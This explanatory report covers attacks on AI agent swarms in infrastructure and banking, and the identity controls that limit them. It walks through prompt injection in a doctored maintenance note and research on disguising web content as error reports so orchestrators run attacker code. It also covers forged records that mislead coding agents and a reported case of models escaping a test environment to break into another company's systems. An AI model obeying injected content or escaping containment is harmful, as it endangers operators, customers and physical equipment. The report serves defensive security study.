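# Manipulation of AI agent swarms in critical infrastructure and the role of identity controls

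## AI agents in infrastructure and the credentials they carry

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as a database, an email account, a payment system or the program that adjusts a mobile-phone antenna. Most current agents use a large language model, a system trained to read and write text, like the one behind ChatGPT. A chatbot gives a person an answer to use as they choose, whereas an agent takes the action itself. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation (which maintains a widely used standard for logging in to online services), traces much of the security problem to how agents receive instructions. A system can record a button click as a clear grant of permission, but when someone forwards an email thread with a short request on top, the agent has to infer both what the sender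 wants and how much the sender has allowed.

Companies increasingly run AI agents in swarms, which are groups of agents that exchange messages, data or tasks (technical papers call them "multi-agent systems"). Many swarms have an orchestrator, an agent or program that decides which member acts next. Some agents also create helpers for parts of a job, so the membership can change during the work. Splitting the work keeps each agent's job narrow, but agents then act on what other agents tell them, so a mistake or a deliberate falsehood can spread from one agent to others. Identity controls establish which agent is making a request, on whose behalf, and what it may do.

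Critical infrastructure is the power, water, transport, communications, health and payment systems on which a society depends. It runs on both office IT, which handles documents, accounts and email, and operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor and control physical processes. A wrong command in OT can open a valve or black out a street, while one in office IT may leak a file or pay the wrong supplier, and staff can often reverse a payment.

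Blocking a command can also cause damage. If a security check refuses a legitimate order to reduce the load on an overheating transformer, the transformer keeps heating. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, reserves the word "safety" for physical harm to people or property. It counts false alarms from AI among the risks because they can halt a process needlessly and distract operators into further errors. Before a control room refuses a doubtful command, somebody has to work out what the refusal would do, whereas a bank's back office can sensibly refuse by default.

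The same agencies use the Purdue Model, a standard way of dividing an industrial company's networks into levels, to describe where AI is used. Level 0 holds the sensors and actuators, level 1 the local controllers, level 2 the screens and supervisory systems that operators use to run a process, and level 3 the systems for a whole site. Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks. Predictive models, which learn from past data to flag a failing pump or forecast maintenance, typically work on levels 0 to 3. Language models typically work on levels 4 and 5, sometimes on data exported from the plant, and the agencies list agents there as well. Their table mixes established and potential uses, so it shows where each type of AI is expected to be used but doesn't count what companies have installed.

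### Where agents are at work

Observers tend to describe health care and finance as early adopters and physical control as the laggard. Operators' own statements support this for finance. BNY, a New York bank that looks after securities for other institutions, had more than 100 "digital employees" in October 2025, according to Axios' *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* (2025), and roughly 140 by April 2026, according to PYMNTS's *BNY's AI Strategy Signals a New Era of Platform Banking* (2026). A digital employee can combine several agents, and the bank gives it a login and an email address so that it can work in the bank's systems as a person would. Microsoft's *The making of a Frontier Firm*, a supplier's account, also lists an avatar and an employee number. BNY's chief executive, Robin Vince, has said that one digital employee, called Payment Pete, has daily tasks and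 a human manager who is responsible for its training and the quality of its work, according to El Economista's *Bancos de Wall Street aceleran uso de asistentes digitales* (2026).

BNY's use of agents appears typical of the largest US banks but may not be typical of banks in general. El Economista cites a KPMG survey of June 2026 in which 51% of banks were testing agents. Reuters reported in November 2026, in an article carried by Hindustan Times as *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents*, that all the major US banks were deploying them, in areas including wealth management, payments and corporate functions. Some uses are still trials. PYMNTS's *BNY and Microsoft Let AI Agents Haggle Over Treasurys* describes a completed pilot in which the two companies had agents represent both the buyer and the seller of US Treasury bills (short-term government debt)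 and negotiate the price within preset limits. The same article reports that 47% of chief financial officers would give agents no access to treasury management.

Statements by banks, telecoms companies and grid operators about themselves do not show whether hospitals are as far along as banks.

Telecoms fits the usual ranking least well. In November 2025 Deutsche Telekom put a swarm called the RAN Guardian Agent to work on its German mobile network. (The RAN, or radio access network, is the antennas and the equipment that connects phones to them.) One agent scans public sources such as online directories and social media for coming events and estimates how large each will be. A second assesses whether the nearby antennas can carry the expected traffic. A third carries out the remedy, such as reallocating capacity or changing a configuration, and records what it did.

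The swarm makes some of these changes to live equipment without waiting for a person, but it does so sparingly. Deutsche Telekom (2026) reports that the swarm triggered over 100 remedial actions autonomously at Christmas markets in its first month. During the Carnival season in February, it identified around 130 large events served by 611 mobile sites, and only five of those sites reached peak load and needed adjusting. The company's press releases give different figures for the swarm's speed. In the first, work that took roughly an hour takes a few minutes; in the later one, work that took hours takes about a minute. A larger swarm called MINDR, meant to diagnose faults across the whole network, had passed Deutsche Telekom's own tests by early 2026, with the first production releases planned for later in the year.

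Electricity is further behind, but one major grid operator has reportedly moved beyond a pilot. The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) runs most of California's grid. It also coordinates reliability for much of the western United States, and in that role receives more than 500 new requests a day to take generating plant out of service and another 200 for transmission equipment. CAISO's own statement, *ISO 2025 Year in Review* (Mainzer, 2025), called its use of language models on planned maintenance requests a pilot. By the summer of 2026 the system was in production, according to *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* (Khuhro, 2026). That change of status rests on the vendor's account, because Khuhro is an executive at OATI, which built the system, and his article summarises a conference panel at which a CAISO representative presented the results.

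The Californian swarm does office work about physical equipment. One agent writes a nightly report on the next day's outage requests, covering more than 500 in under eight minutes. Another answers questions about operating procedures and cites its sources, and a third watches critical outages and raises alerts. The agents share context through a common orchestrator. Human reviewers see the evidence and make the final decisions, and none of the functions Khuhro describes includes operating a switch. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* notes that most AI tools in the energy sector have so far done forecasting. Assistants that reason about the state of the grid alongside an operator, such as Argonne National Laboratory's GridMind, come from research groups.

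In the power sector, then, the lag in physical control looks real. The German mobile network is the exception, because a chain of agents there already connects text that strangers posted online to the settings of live equipment.

### One request at a fictional distributor

Eastmere Power, an invented company used here to illustrate agents' credentials, distributes electricity to a small city. It runs a swarm of three agents under an orchestrator, and its control system can open and close switches remotely.

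On a hot afternoon, the shift operator asks the swarm to keep the Mill Lane transformer within its limit that evening. The orchestrator first calls the forecasting agent, which uses meter data and a weather feed to predict an overload at six o'clock. The planning agent checks the network map and the maintenance crews' notes, then proposes moving part of the load to a neighbouring substation by closing switch 14 and then opening switch 9. The operator approves, and the switching agent sends the two commands.

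A principal is any person, program or agent that a system recognises as having its own permissions. A credential is a password, key, token or certificate that a principal uses to prove its identity. The five principals in the Eastmere case are the operator, the orchestrator and the three agents.

| Step | Credential | What it proves | What it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator makes the request | Her password and a hardware key | The shift operator is asking | Requesting plans and approving switching in her district |
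| The orchestrator takes the job | Its own certificate, plus a token naming the operator and the orchestrator | The orchestrator acts for her | Handing out parts of this job until seven o'clock |
| The forecasting agent reads data | Its own short-lived certificate | The registered forecasting agent is asking | Reading meter data and the weather feed |
| The planning agent drafts a plan | Its own certificate and a narrower token | Which agent is drafting, and for whom | Reading the map and the notes, and writing a proposal |
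| The operator approves | A digital signature from her hardware key | She approved this exact plan | The two switch operations in the plan |
| The switching agent sends the commands | Its own certificate, a token and the signed approval | This agent is carrying out her plan | Closing switch 14 and opening switch 9 before seven o'clock |

Each credential proves only that the requester holds a particular secret. The third column is true as long as nobody else has obtained that secret.

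Authentication is checking who is making a request, and at Eastmere it happens at every row of the table. Authorization is deciding whether the requester may do what it asks. The control system could authenticate the forecasting agent and still refuse its request, because the agent only has permission to read data. South points out that when an agent works for a person, a service has to authenticate both the agent and the person, and also capture the person's intention to give the agent a particular permission.

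The operator delegates some of her authority to the orchestrator, which delegates a smaller part to the planning agent. The record of who passed what to whom is the delegation chain. A common format for digital tokens already has a field for this, so a token can separately identify the person whose authority is in use and the program using it. Delegation gets harder as the chain grows. South finds no clear mechanism for reducing permissions at each step when one agent briefs a second and the second creates a third. Existing standards work well within one organisation that runs its own login service, but poorly when agents belong to different companies or keep working for hours after the person who started them has left.

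Eastmere enforces all this at a gateway between the agents and the control system. The gateway is an action gate, a check outside the agent that allows or blocks a proposed action before it takes effect. It intercepts each command and checks it with a separate policy service, which approves or rejects it. If the control system is older than the agents and accepts only one simple key, the gateway can also inspect the agent's detailed token and exchange it for that key. This is practical, but the control system's own log will show the gateway as the sender of every command, so after an accident investigators will depend on the gateway's records to learn which agent sent a command and on whose behalf.

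These credentials all identify who is making a request. But the planning agent also reads the crews' notes, and a language model takes in its instructions and its working material as one run of text. Suppose a note about a rusty cabinet ends by telling the planner to open switch 22 as well, claiming that the control room has already agreed. If the model obeys, the note's writer has carried out a prompt injection, which means placing instructions in material that an AI model reads so that it treats them as orders. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance that ASD's ACSC (Australia's cyber security agency) and its partners issued in May 2026, describes an office version of this attack, in which a phishing email causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware. Eastmere's planner cannot operate switch 22, but it can add the switch to the plan, leaving the operator to catch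 the change. Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy, because someone who lacks its legitimate authority gets it to use that authority for them.

### Shortcuts that weaken the chain

Eastmere as described has done its homework. Real projects run late, and it is easy to see how the careful version decays.

If the engineers give all the agents one shared key to avoid spending another month issuing separate ones, the gateway can't distinguish the forecasting agent from the switching agent, so it has to give both every permission that either needs. An attacker will look for the least protected copy of the key, which is probably the forecasting agent's, since a program that reads weather data doesn't seem dangerous. Revoking a stolen key also stops the entire swarm, possibly while the transformer needs attention.

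The switching agent might also receive permission to operate every switch in the city during a winter storm, then keep it because nobody revokes it. Permissions with no end date are especially tempting for agents because a long job can outlast its original token, and a token that never expires is a quick fix. South instead recommends expiry, secure renewal and prompt revocation, along with a formal process for retiring an agent that removes both its identity and its current password from every connected system. A related mistake is to check permissions only when the agent starts and rely on that result for the rest of the day.

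Letting an agent borrow a person's login does the most harm to an investigation. The planning agent runs inside the operator's own session because she has all the permissions it could need. The log then records every action it takes under her name. South reports that services today often record a request an agent makes on a user's behalf exactly as if the user had made it. Identity engineers also call this "impersonation", even when no attacker is involved. The agent also gains the operator's other permissions, including the authority to approve its own plans.

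BNY's digital employees, which have their own logins and managers, avoid that problem. But where a digital employee is a group of agents sharing one login, the login identifies only the group, and further records are needed to find the agent that acted. Other banks have been tightening their controls on agents since the summer of 2026, when OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026), as carried by Hindustan Times, cites unnamed banking and industry sources. It reports that the banks are restricting the credentials they issue to agents, keeping passwords and activity records out of the agents' reach, and limiting how long an agent may keep working. The German version, Reuters' *Insider*, reports that they are looking for ways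 to detect an AI that misuses an employee's login. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) make a more ambitious proposal, agent IDs for critical infrastructure. An agent ID is a persistent, verifiable identifier that an agent presents to the services it contacts.

### Three routes of attack

An outsider has three ways to make Eastmere's swarm throw the wrong switch. How well identity controls block each one is an empirical question.

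- **Impersonation:** the attacker poses as a member of the swarm, with a stolen, forged or extra identity. A thief who has copied the switching agent's key sends the command to open switch 9 from a laptop.
- **Hijacking:** hostile content leads a genuine, correctly identified agent to serve the attacker. The planning agent reads the doctored note about the rusty cabinet and adds switch 22 to its plan.
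- **False evidence:** honest agents act wrongly because somebody has falsified the data they rely on. Tampered meter readings show the Mill Lane transformer close to overload when it is nearly idle, and the swarm moves load onto a substation that has no room for it.

An attacker can combine these routes, for instance by stealing a meter's key to send false readings. Hijacking and false evidence can also arrive through the same input. The first agent in Deutsche Telekom's swarm reads social media, where anyone can post. A post containing an instruction to the agent would be an attempt at hijacking. A few hundred plausible posts about a nonexistent concert would be false evidence, and if they succeeded, the network would prepare for a crowd that would not arrive. Both attacks are hypothetical. Deutsche Telekom says the agent automatically verifies the information it gathers, but its announcement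 does not explain how.

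## What theory proves about false and dishonest members of a group

One common defence against a lying or faulty agent is to ask several agents and act on the answer most of them give. Engineers built reliable computers this way long before language models existed, by having several processors compute the same result and vote on it. Mathematicians and computer scientists have since proved how many faulty or dishonest members such a group can tolerate. Their theorems hold for any software that meets the assumptions, but AI agents fit several of those assumptions poorly.

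Suppose Eastmere Power runs seven forecasting agents instead of one, and each reports the current in the same cable, in amps. Five honest agents report 99, 100, 100, 101 and 102. An attacker controls the other two, and both report 500. The average of the seven reports is about 215, which is useless. The median (the middle value once the reports are in order) is 101, so the two false reports do almost no harm. This works only if all the honest agents see the same seven reports.

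### Agreeing on what each member reported

The attacker's agents can send different false values to different honest agents. They could report 500 to some and 20 to others, and the honest agents would then compute medians from different lists, with some getting 101 and others 100. If the cable's limit lies between those two values, part of the swarm would decide to move load and the rest would not.

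*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes this difficulty using generals who are camped around an enemy city and can communicate only by messenger. Some of the generals are traitors. A member that may behave arbitrarily, including by telling different members different things, is now called "Byzantine". In the paper's version, a commander sends an order to his lieutenants. All the loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the one he sent. A swarm can apply a solution to its reports by having each agent take a turn as commander and announce its own number, so that every honest agent ends up with the same list of numbers.

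Suppose a group consists of a commander and two lieutenants who exchange unsigned messages. If one of the three is a traitor, the group cannot guarantee both that loyal lieutenants follow the same order and that they follow a loyal commander's order. For example, the first lieutenant receives "attack" from the commander, and the second lieutenant claims to have received "retreat". The first lieutenant cannot tell whether the second is lying or the commander sent two different orders. He has to attack, because the commander may be loyal. By the same reasoning, a lieutenant who receives "retreat" has to retreat. A treacherous commander can therefore split two loyal lieutenants by sending a different order to each.

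The result extends to larger groups. If some method let 3m members withstand m traitors, three generals could use it to solve the three-member problem by each playing the parts of m members. Since that problem has no solution, the group needs at least 3m + 1 members, and Lamport and colleagues give a method that works at exactly that size. With four members and one traitor, the commander sends his value, each lieutenant passes on what he received, and each then takes the majority of the three values he holds. If one lieutenant lies, the other two each still hold two correct copies. If the commander lies, all three lieutenants hold the same three values, so they reach the same result.

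Eastmere's seven agents can withstand at most two traitors, since 3 × 2 + 1 is seven. Guarding against more traitors requires more rounds of relaying, and the number of messages grows quickly. By the paper's formula, seven members guarding against two traitors may send up to 120 messages to settle a single report.

Digital signatures remove the 3m + 1 requirement. Lamport and colleagues assume that nobody can forge a loyal member's signature or alter a signed message without detection, and that anyone can check a signature. If a commander signs two different orders, the lieutenants find both when they compare what they received, and they know he is a traitor. The loyal members can then reach agreement however many traitors there are.

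Signatures let the honest members agree on what each member said, but the swarm still has to turn those statements into a decision. For that step, "The Byzantine Generals Problem" suggests a majority vote, which a small number of traitors can swing only if the loyal members are almost evenly divided. But if four of Eastmere's seven agents were traitors and every message was signed, the three honest agents would agree on a list in which most of the numbers were false.

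The unsigned version also depends on identity, because Lamport and colleagues assume that each member knows who sent every message it receives. They explain that a faulty processor must be unable to impersonate a sound one, which in 1982 meant running a fixed line between each pair of processors. Many agent swarms instead pass all messages through an orchestrator. It could alter or invent unsigned messages, so it also has to count as a possible traitor.

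The theorem also assumes that loyal members carry out the method correctly. An agent that misreads a colleague's message and passes on the wrong number counts as one of the m traitors, even though it has no bad intentions. A designer who sets m by estimating how many agents an attacker could capture therefore leaves no room for ordinary mistakes.

### Discarding extreme values

In a large swarm, each agent may hear from only a few neighbours, and relaying every report to everyone would be slow. Each agent can instead start with its own estimate and repeatedly move it towards its neighbours' estimates until they all converge. The simplest rule, averaging, is unsafe because a single agent that never changes its estimate can pull all the others to it.

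*Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) studied a safer rule. The designer chooses F, the maximum number of members that might misbehave. In each round, an agent discards up to F of its neighbours' highest values above its own and up to F of their lowest values below it, then averages the rest with its own. If F is two, an Eastmere agent that reported 100 discards both 500s and the 99, then averages its own 100 with the remaining 100, 101 and 102 to get 100.75.

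Whether the honest agents converge depends on who hears from whom. To state the condition, divide some or all of the members into two groups that don't overlap, and call a member well informed if it hears from at least F + 1 members outside its own group. The network is rich enough if, for every possible pair of groups, at least one of these holds:

- every member of the first group is well informed;
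- every member of the second group is well informed;
- the two groups together contain at least F + 1 well-informed members.

LeBlanc and colleagues call such a network (F + 1, F + 1)-robust. Convergence fails when two camps of honest members each stick to their own value. If the network meets the condition, at least one honest member in those camps hears from at least F + 1 members outside its own camp. It can discard at most F of the outside values that would move it towards the other camp, so it must use at least one, and its own value changes. LeBlanc and colleagues prove that the honest members always converge if the network meets this condition, and that F dishonest members in the right positions can prevent convergence if it doesn't.

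That theorem covers members that send the same false value to all their neighbours. For Byzantine members, which can send different values to different neighbours, the condition applies to the network of honest members alone. Of any two groups of honest members, at least one must contain a member who hears from F + 1 honest members outside that group.

A network with many connections can still fail to reach agreement under this rule, even when every member is honest. One of the paper's examples has eight members in two groups of four, where each member hears from everyone in its own group and from two members of the other. An attacker would have to remove five members to cut this network in two. But if one group starts at 10, the other starts at 20, and the rule is set to protect against two liars (F = 2), every member discards the values from its two outside neighbours as extreme. No member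 ever changes its value, so the two groups never agree.

An engineer can't easily check whether a large existing network meets the condition, because the authors know of no efficient way to test every pair of groups. Building a network that meets it is easier, because a small network that already does will continue to as long as each new member hears from at least 2F + 1 existing ones. Even when every member hears from every other, the guarantee covers at most three misbehaving members out of seven, or five out of eleven.

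Even when the honest members converge on a value within the range of their own starting values, an attacker may be able to choose that value. In a simulation with 14 members, one malicious member could not push the others outside that range, but LeBlanc and colleagues note that it could steer them to any value inside it. This hardly matters when honest readings run from 99 to 102 amps, but if honest forecasts of tomorrow's peak ran from 80 to 130, the attacker could choose any forecast in that range.

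### One attacker, many identities

Both theorems limit the number of bad members. Neither considers where members come from. Suppose that Eastmere's swarm accepts new agents freely, and the attacker enrols more of them, all reporting 500. (When the number of reports is even, the median is the average of the middle two.)

| Members | Honest reports | Reports of 500 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 | 2 | 101 |
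| 8 | 5 | 3 | 101.5 |
| 9 | 5 | 4 | 102 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 301 |
| 11 | 5 | 6 | 500 |

The first two extra identities barely move the median, but the next two let the attacker set it. An operator watching the median would see it drift by an amp and then jump. The attacker did not steal or forge a credential, because each new agent has its own valid key. Signed messages would not help, because the five honest agents would agree on which eleven reports they had received and would all calculate 500.

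In a Sybil attack, one attacker enters a group under many identities. Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, asked whether the members of an open network could prevent this by themselves. In his model, members know one another only through messages, and all of them can use cryptography. A member's identity could be a fingerprint of its public key. Nobody else can use that identity, and it stays the same between conversations, so other members can recognize a correspondent they have dealt with before. But one machine can generate as many keys as it likes, so cryptography cannot show that two correspondents are different machines.

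If no authority vouches for identities, the only direct evidence that two of them are separate is that together they can do something one machine could not, such as solving two hard puzzles at once. Douceur proves that an attacker with ten times the computing power of the weakest legitimate member can still pass as ten members, and that if the tests take place at different times, one machine can take them in turn and pass as any number.

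If a newcomer needs only five existing members to vouch for it, five colluding members can admit an unlimited number of invented ones. Even a lone attacker with an ordinary machine can gain extra identities if members don't coordinate when they run their tests. Among 100 honest members, the attacker can show a different identity to each group of five and collect 20 identities.

Douceur concludes that a network without an authority would need nearly equal resources for every member, simultaneous testing across the whole system, and more members vouching for each newcomer than there are faulty members. He judges that no large system can meet these conditions in practice, but his proofs don't depend on that judgement. The judgement seems likely to hold for AI agents, because anyone can rent computing power by the hour and start another copy of an agent with one command.

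Unlike an open network, Eastmere registers its own agents and issues their certificates, so it is the authority that Douceur assumed was absent. The security of its votes therefore depends on the registry, because anyone who can get it to issue a certificate can create a voter. Agents that create their own helpers are an obvious weak point. If every helper receives an identity and a vote, an attacker who hijacks one of these agents can create enough helpers to outvote the rest without involving the registry's staff. Eastmere could avoid this by giving votes only to agents that a person has registered, not to their helpers. Swarms that span several companies are harder to protect, because the companies must first agree on whose register to use.

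Some systems rely on an authority implicitly. Douceur's example is a storage network that identified its members partly by their internet addresses, and so depended on the bodies that allocate those addresses. He warned that a proposed privacy feature for the internet's newer addressing system would largely undo that protection, although it was designed for a different purpose.

### One false meter

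Suppose the seven registered agents are all honest and all read the same meter. The cable is carrying 100 amps, but an attacker has altered the meter to show 60. Every signature is valid and every agent is who it claims to be, but all seven report 60, so the median is 60. It would still be 60 if another hundred honest agents read the same meter.

Lamport and colleagues recognised this limit. They point out that a solution to the generals' problem guarantees that all the sound processors use the same input, but a faulty input device may supply a meaningless one. For important inputs they recommend several separate devices, such as multiple radars in a missile defence system. If each Eastmere agent had its own meter on the cable, the attacker would have to falsify four of the seven meters to control the median.

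Identity controls help with part of this problem. A meter that signs its readings prevents an outsider from inventing readings or changing them on their way to the agents. But signing doesn't help if someone has miscalibrated the meter or tampered with its sensor, because the meter will still sign the wrong readings. Experiments on simulated grids are needed to determine how far falsified measurements mislead agents in a working control room.

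### The confused deputy

Hijacking requires only a confused deputy, not extra members or altered meters. Hardy (1988) introduced the term in *The Confused Deputy* with what he calls a nearly true story about Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can execute. Engineers had given the compiler permission to write files in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Customers could also name a file to receive debugging information, and one customer named the billing file. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write to that file, then let it overwrite the records.

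Every check gave the correct answer. The customer was entitled to run the compiler, and the compiler was genuine and had permission to write in that directory. Hardy traces the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, its own permission and the customer's, and no way to indicate which one it was using for a particular file.

The obvious fixes were inadequate. The compiler could refuse to write debugging output in its own directory, but someone with proper access might legitimately ask for that. It could refuse to write to the billing file, but the directory held other sensitive files. Tymshare's engineers added a command for switching between the two authorities, then found that some programs needed more than two. Hardy prefers to use a capability, a token that identifies a file and grants permission to use it. A customer who cannot write to the billing file has no such token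 to give the compiler.

Capabilities are a partial defence against confused deputy attacks. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, formally defined the problem and studied it in a small programming language. Ordinary authorization checks offered no defence. Capabilities stopped attacks like the one on the billing file, in which the attacker names the target, but not every attack in which the attacker only influences what the deputy does with its own permissions. Capabilities would be enough under further restrictions, but these made the language useless for almost all practical purposes. Tracking where data came from, and blocking actions that the attacker's data had influenced, worked with fewer restrictions.

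Both halves of that result apply to the doctored maintenance note at Eastmere. If the planning agent holds tokens only for switches 14 and 9, a note with an instruction to include switch 22 will fail. But if the note leads the agent to open switch 9 before closing switch 14, customers could lose power even though the plan uses only the permissions the job requires. Somebody also has to decide which switches the job requires before issuing the tokens, and the planner was supposed to make that decision.

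Data tracking is harder to apply to language model agents. Rajani and colleagues worked with programs where each value can be followed through the code. When a language model writes the plan, a cautious tracker would have to treat every step as influenced by whoever wrote the notes.

If the swarm votes, a hijacked agent is a Byzantine member, meaning one that may lie or behave arbitrarily, with a valid identity. Seven agents can tolerate two such members, but that limit is exceeded if all seven read and believe the same malicious note.

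### Reviewers that fail together

Suppose three agents review each switching plan, a majority decides, and a deceptive note fools each agent with probability 0.1. If they err independently, the chance that at least two are fooled is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. If the same notes fool all three, the chance is 10%, and the second and third reviewers add no protection. None of the identity controls described so far shows which case applies, because three copies of one model can hold three valid certificates.

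Measurements from 2025 and 2026 suggest that using three different models helps less than one would hope. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among the wrong options. On the other, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random guessing. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design shared more errors.

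Models from different suppliers can still make the same errors. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers allowed for company and design, so better models may not solve the problem. Shared errors also matter in any swarm where one agent checks another. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark the others' answers, it overrated models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake.

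*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimates how many independent judges a group with shared errors is equivalent to. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people on each of 1,000 items. By the formula used, k judges whose errors have an average correlation of r carry about as much information as k / (1 + (k − 1)r) independent judges. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. With that average correlation, adding more judges could not raise the figure above about 2.6.

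The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. A majority of independent judges with the same individual accuracy would be expected to be right about 94% of the time. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, which would be expected less than once if they were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time, which may be the most useful figure for anyone designing an approval step.

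People disagree about many of the test sentences, so some of the "errors" may be debatable. Kohli measured each item's difficulty by human disagreement and found that difficulty explained only 6.8% of the shortfall, or 13.5% with a finer division. A different task, choosing the better of two answers, also gave about two effective votes.

Other groups of models have done somewhat better or worse. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten openly available judges are equivalent to 3.51 independent ones. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among fifteen models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4% of the questions.

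*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which studies the case closest to Eastmere's forecasting agents, reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Some correlation is unavoidable because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, but the paper cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, who face surprises too.

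Suppose the three reviewers share a single outcome in 39% of cases and err independently in the rest, which gives their errors the same average correlation as Kohli's panel. By a rough calculation, a majority would then be fooled about 5.6% of the time, twice the rate for independent reviewers. Expanding the group from three to nine would reduce this to about 4%, compared with below 0.1% if the reviewers were independent.

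All of these studies measured ordinary mistakes, with nobody trying to deceive the models. An attacker could do better than the averages imply by testing a note on several public models and keeping the version that fools most of them. But a note tuned to one model's quirks might fail on the others. Finding out which happens would take experiments on working swarms, though the benchmark figures do show that independence shouldn't be assumed. An operator who wants independent reviewers has to measure how often they fail together, or include a different kind of reviewer, such as a program that calculates the flows from separate meters.

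The proofs show that identity controls are indispensable against impersonation, because a swarm cannot rely on a vote count if one attacker can cast several votes. The controls do less against hijacking and false evidence. They establish which agent cast each vote, which is useful afterwards, but some or all of the correctly identified agents can still be wrong.

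## Experiments in taking over groups of language-model agents

The doctored note at Eastmere Power would change what one agent writes in its plan. Hostile content can also change which agent acts next. In many swarms, the orchestrator chooses the next agent based on the reports its agents send back, so a misleading report can lead it to call an agent the job doesn't need, such as one that runs programs. Researchers call this control-flow hijacking. They have tested it and related attacks on working groups of agents, mostly in laboratories where no operator was defending the system.

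### A false status report

Much of the later work builds on *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025). The attack it describes disguises fetched content as an agent's report on how the job is going, such as a progress update or error message. The user asks for something ordinary, like a summary of a web page. The page contains text that resembles a technical error and implies that the content will open only after a further step. The agent that reads the page returns this text as its result. The orchestrator mistakes it for the agent's own error report and calls the agent that runs code, which runs the attacker's program. The reading agent has acted as a confused deputy, because the attacker's request now carries its authority.

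Triedman and colleagues attacked three openly available frameworks for building swarms (AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT), using close to the default settings. They tested four models from 2024, two from OpenAI and two from Google. For most pairings of orchestrator and model, they did 60 runs, with ten for each combination of three error styles and two wordings of the user's request. An attack counted as successful if the swarm got as far as running the hostile program. The researchers had modified the code-running agent to record this and stop.

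The web-page version of the attack succeeded in 88% of runs with Gemini 1.5 Pro and Magentic-One, an AutoGen orchestrator that keeps a running list of tasks. Success rates for other combinations of model and orchestrator ranged from 2% to 100%. The paper gives average success rates of 45% to 64% for its five orchestrators, but a simple average of its figures for each model is higher for four of them.

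The effect of the disguise was clearest with GPT-4o, which never ran the same kind of harmful program when the user asked it to outright. Swarms built on GPT-4o complied in 58% to 90% of runs when the request was disguised as an error report. Conventional prompt injections succeeded at most 1% of the time.

One agent's caution did not protect the group either. In one run, the coding agent refused to write a harmful program, so the file-reading agent wrote it with a comment that nobody should execute it, and another agent then executed it. Having AutoGen run its agents in a fixed order, instead of letting the orchestrator choose the next one, didn't help much. The attack still succeeded in 60% to 100% of those runs, presumably because the code-running agent was in the rotation.

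Unique credentials would not have changed any of these results, since every agent was genuine and every report came from the agent that appeared to have sent it. Narrower authorization could have changed them, because summarising a web page doesn't require running a program, and a check based on the agent's task could have blocked the call. The percentages are out of date, because the models tested are at least two generations old.

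### Forged records and current models

The closest test on 2026 models suggests that explicit orders have become a poor way to mislead an agent, but documents that look like ordinary evidence can still work. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) used two commercial coding products, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. They invented 180 short facts, such as who had designed a piece of equipment. They stored a genuine record of each fact among other files, then added forged records that supported a wrong answer.

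Most of the forgeries had two signs that they were false. They were dated earlier than the record they claimed to correct, and they lacked a reference line that every genuine record had. An attack counted as successful if the system gave the forged answer to a question that it answered correctly without the forgery.

In half of the comparison, a strong model searched the files itself. In the other half, it had to delegate the reading to a cheaper model and answer from that model's report. Claude Opus 5 delegated to Claude Haiku 4.5, and GPT-5.6 Sol delegated to GPT-5.6 Terra.

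| Product and type of forgery | Wrong answers when the strong model read the files (of 180) | Wrong answers when it delegated (of 180) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, note by a senior archivist | 1 | 20 |
| Claude Code, several forgeries combined | 1 | 75 |
| Claude Code, notice of correction | 31 | 128 |
| Claude Code, same notice without the two signs | 175 | 173 |
| Codex, note by a senior archivist | 0 | 44 |
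| Codex, several forgeries combined | 99 | 122 |
| Codex, notice of correction | 172 | 180 |
| Codex, repetition by several later sources | 0 | 0 |

Wang and Mannby emphasise the results in which the strong model almost never erred alone but often erred after delegating. Those results are real, but they depend on which forgery was used. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted the forged notice of correction 172 times when it read the files itself, so delegation could add almost no errors. The models resisted explicit instructions planted in the files in every setting where the researchers tried them.

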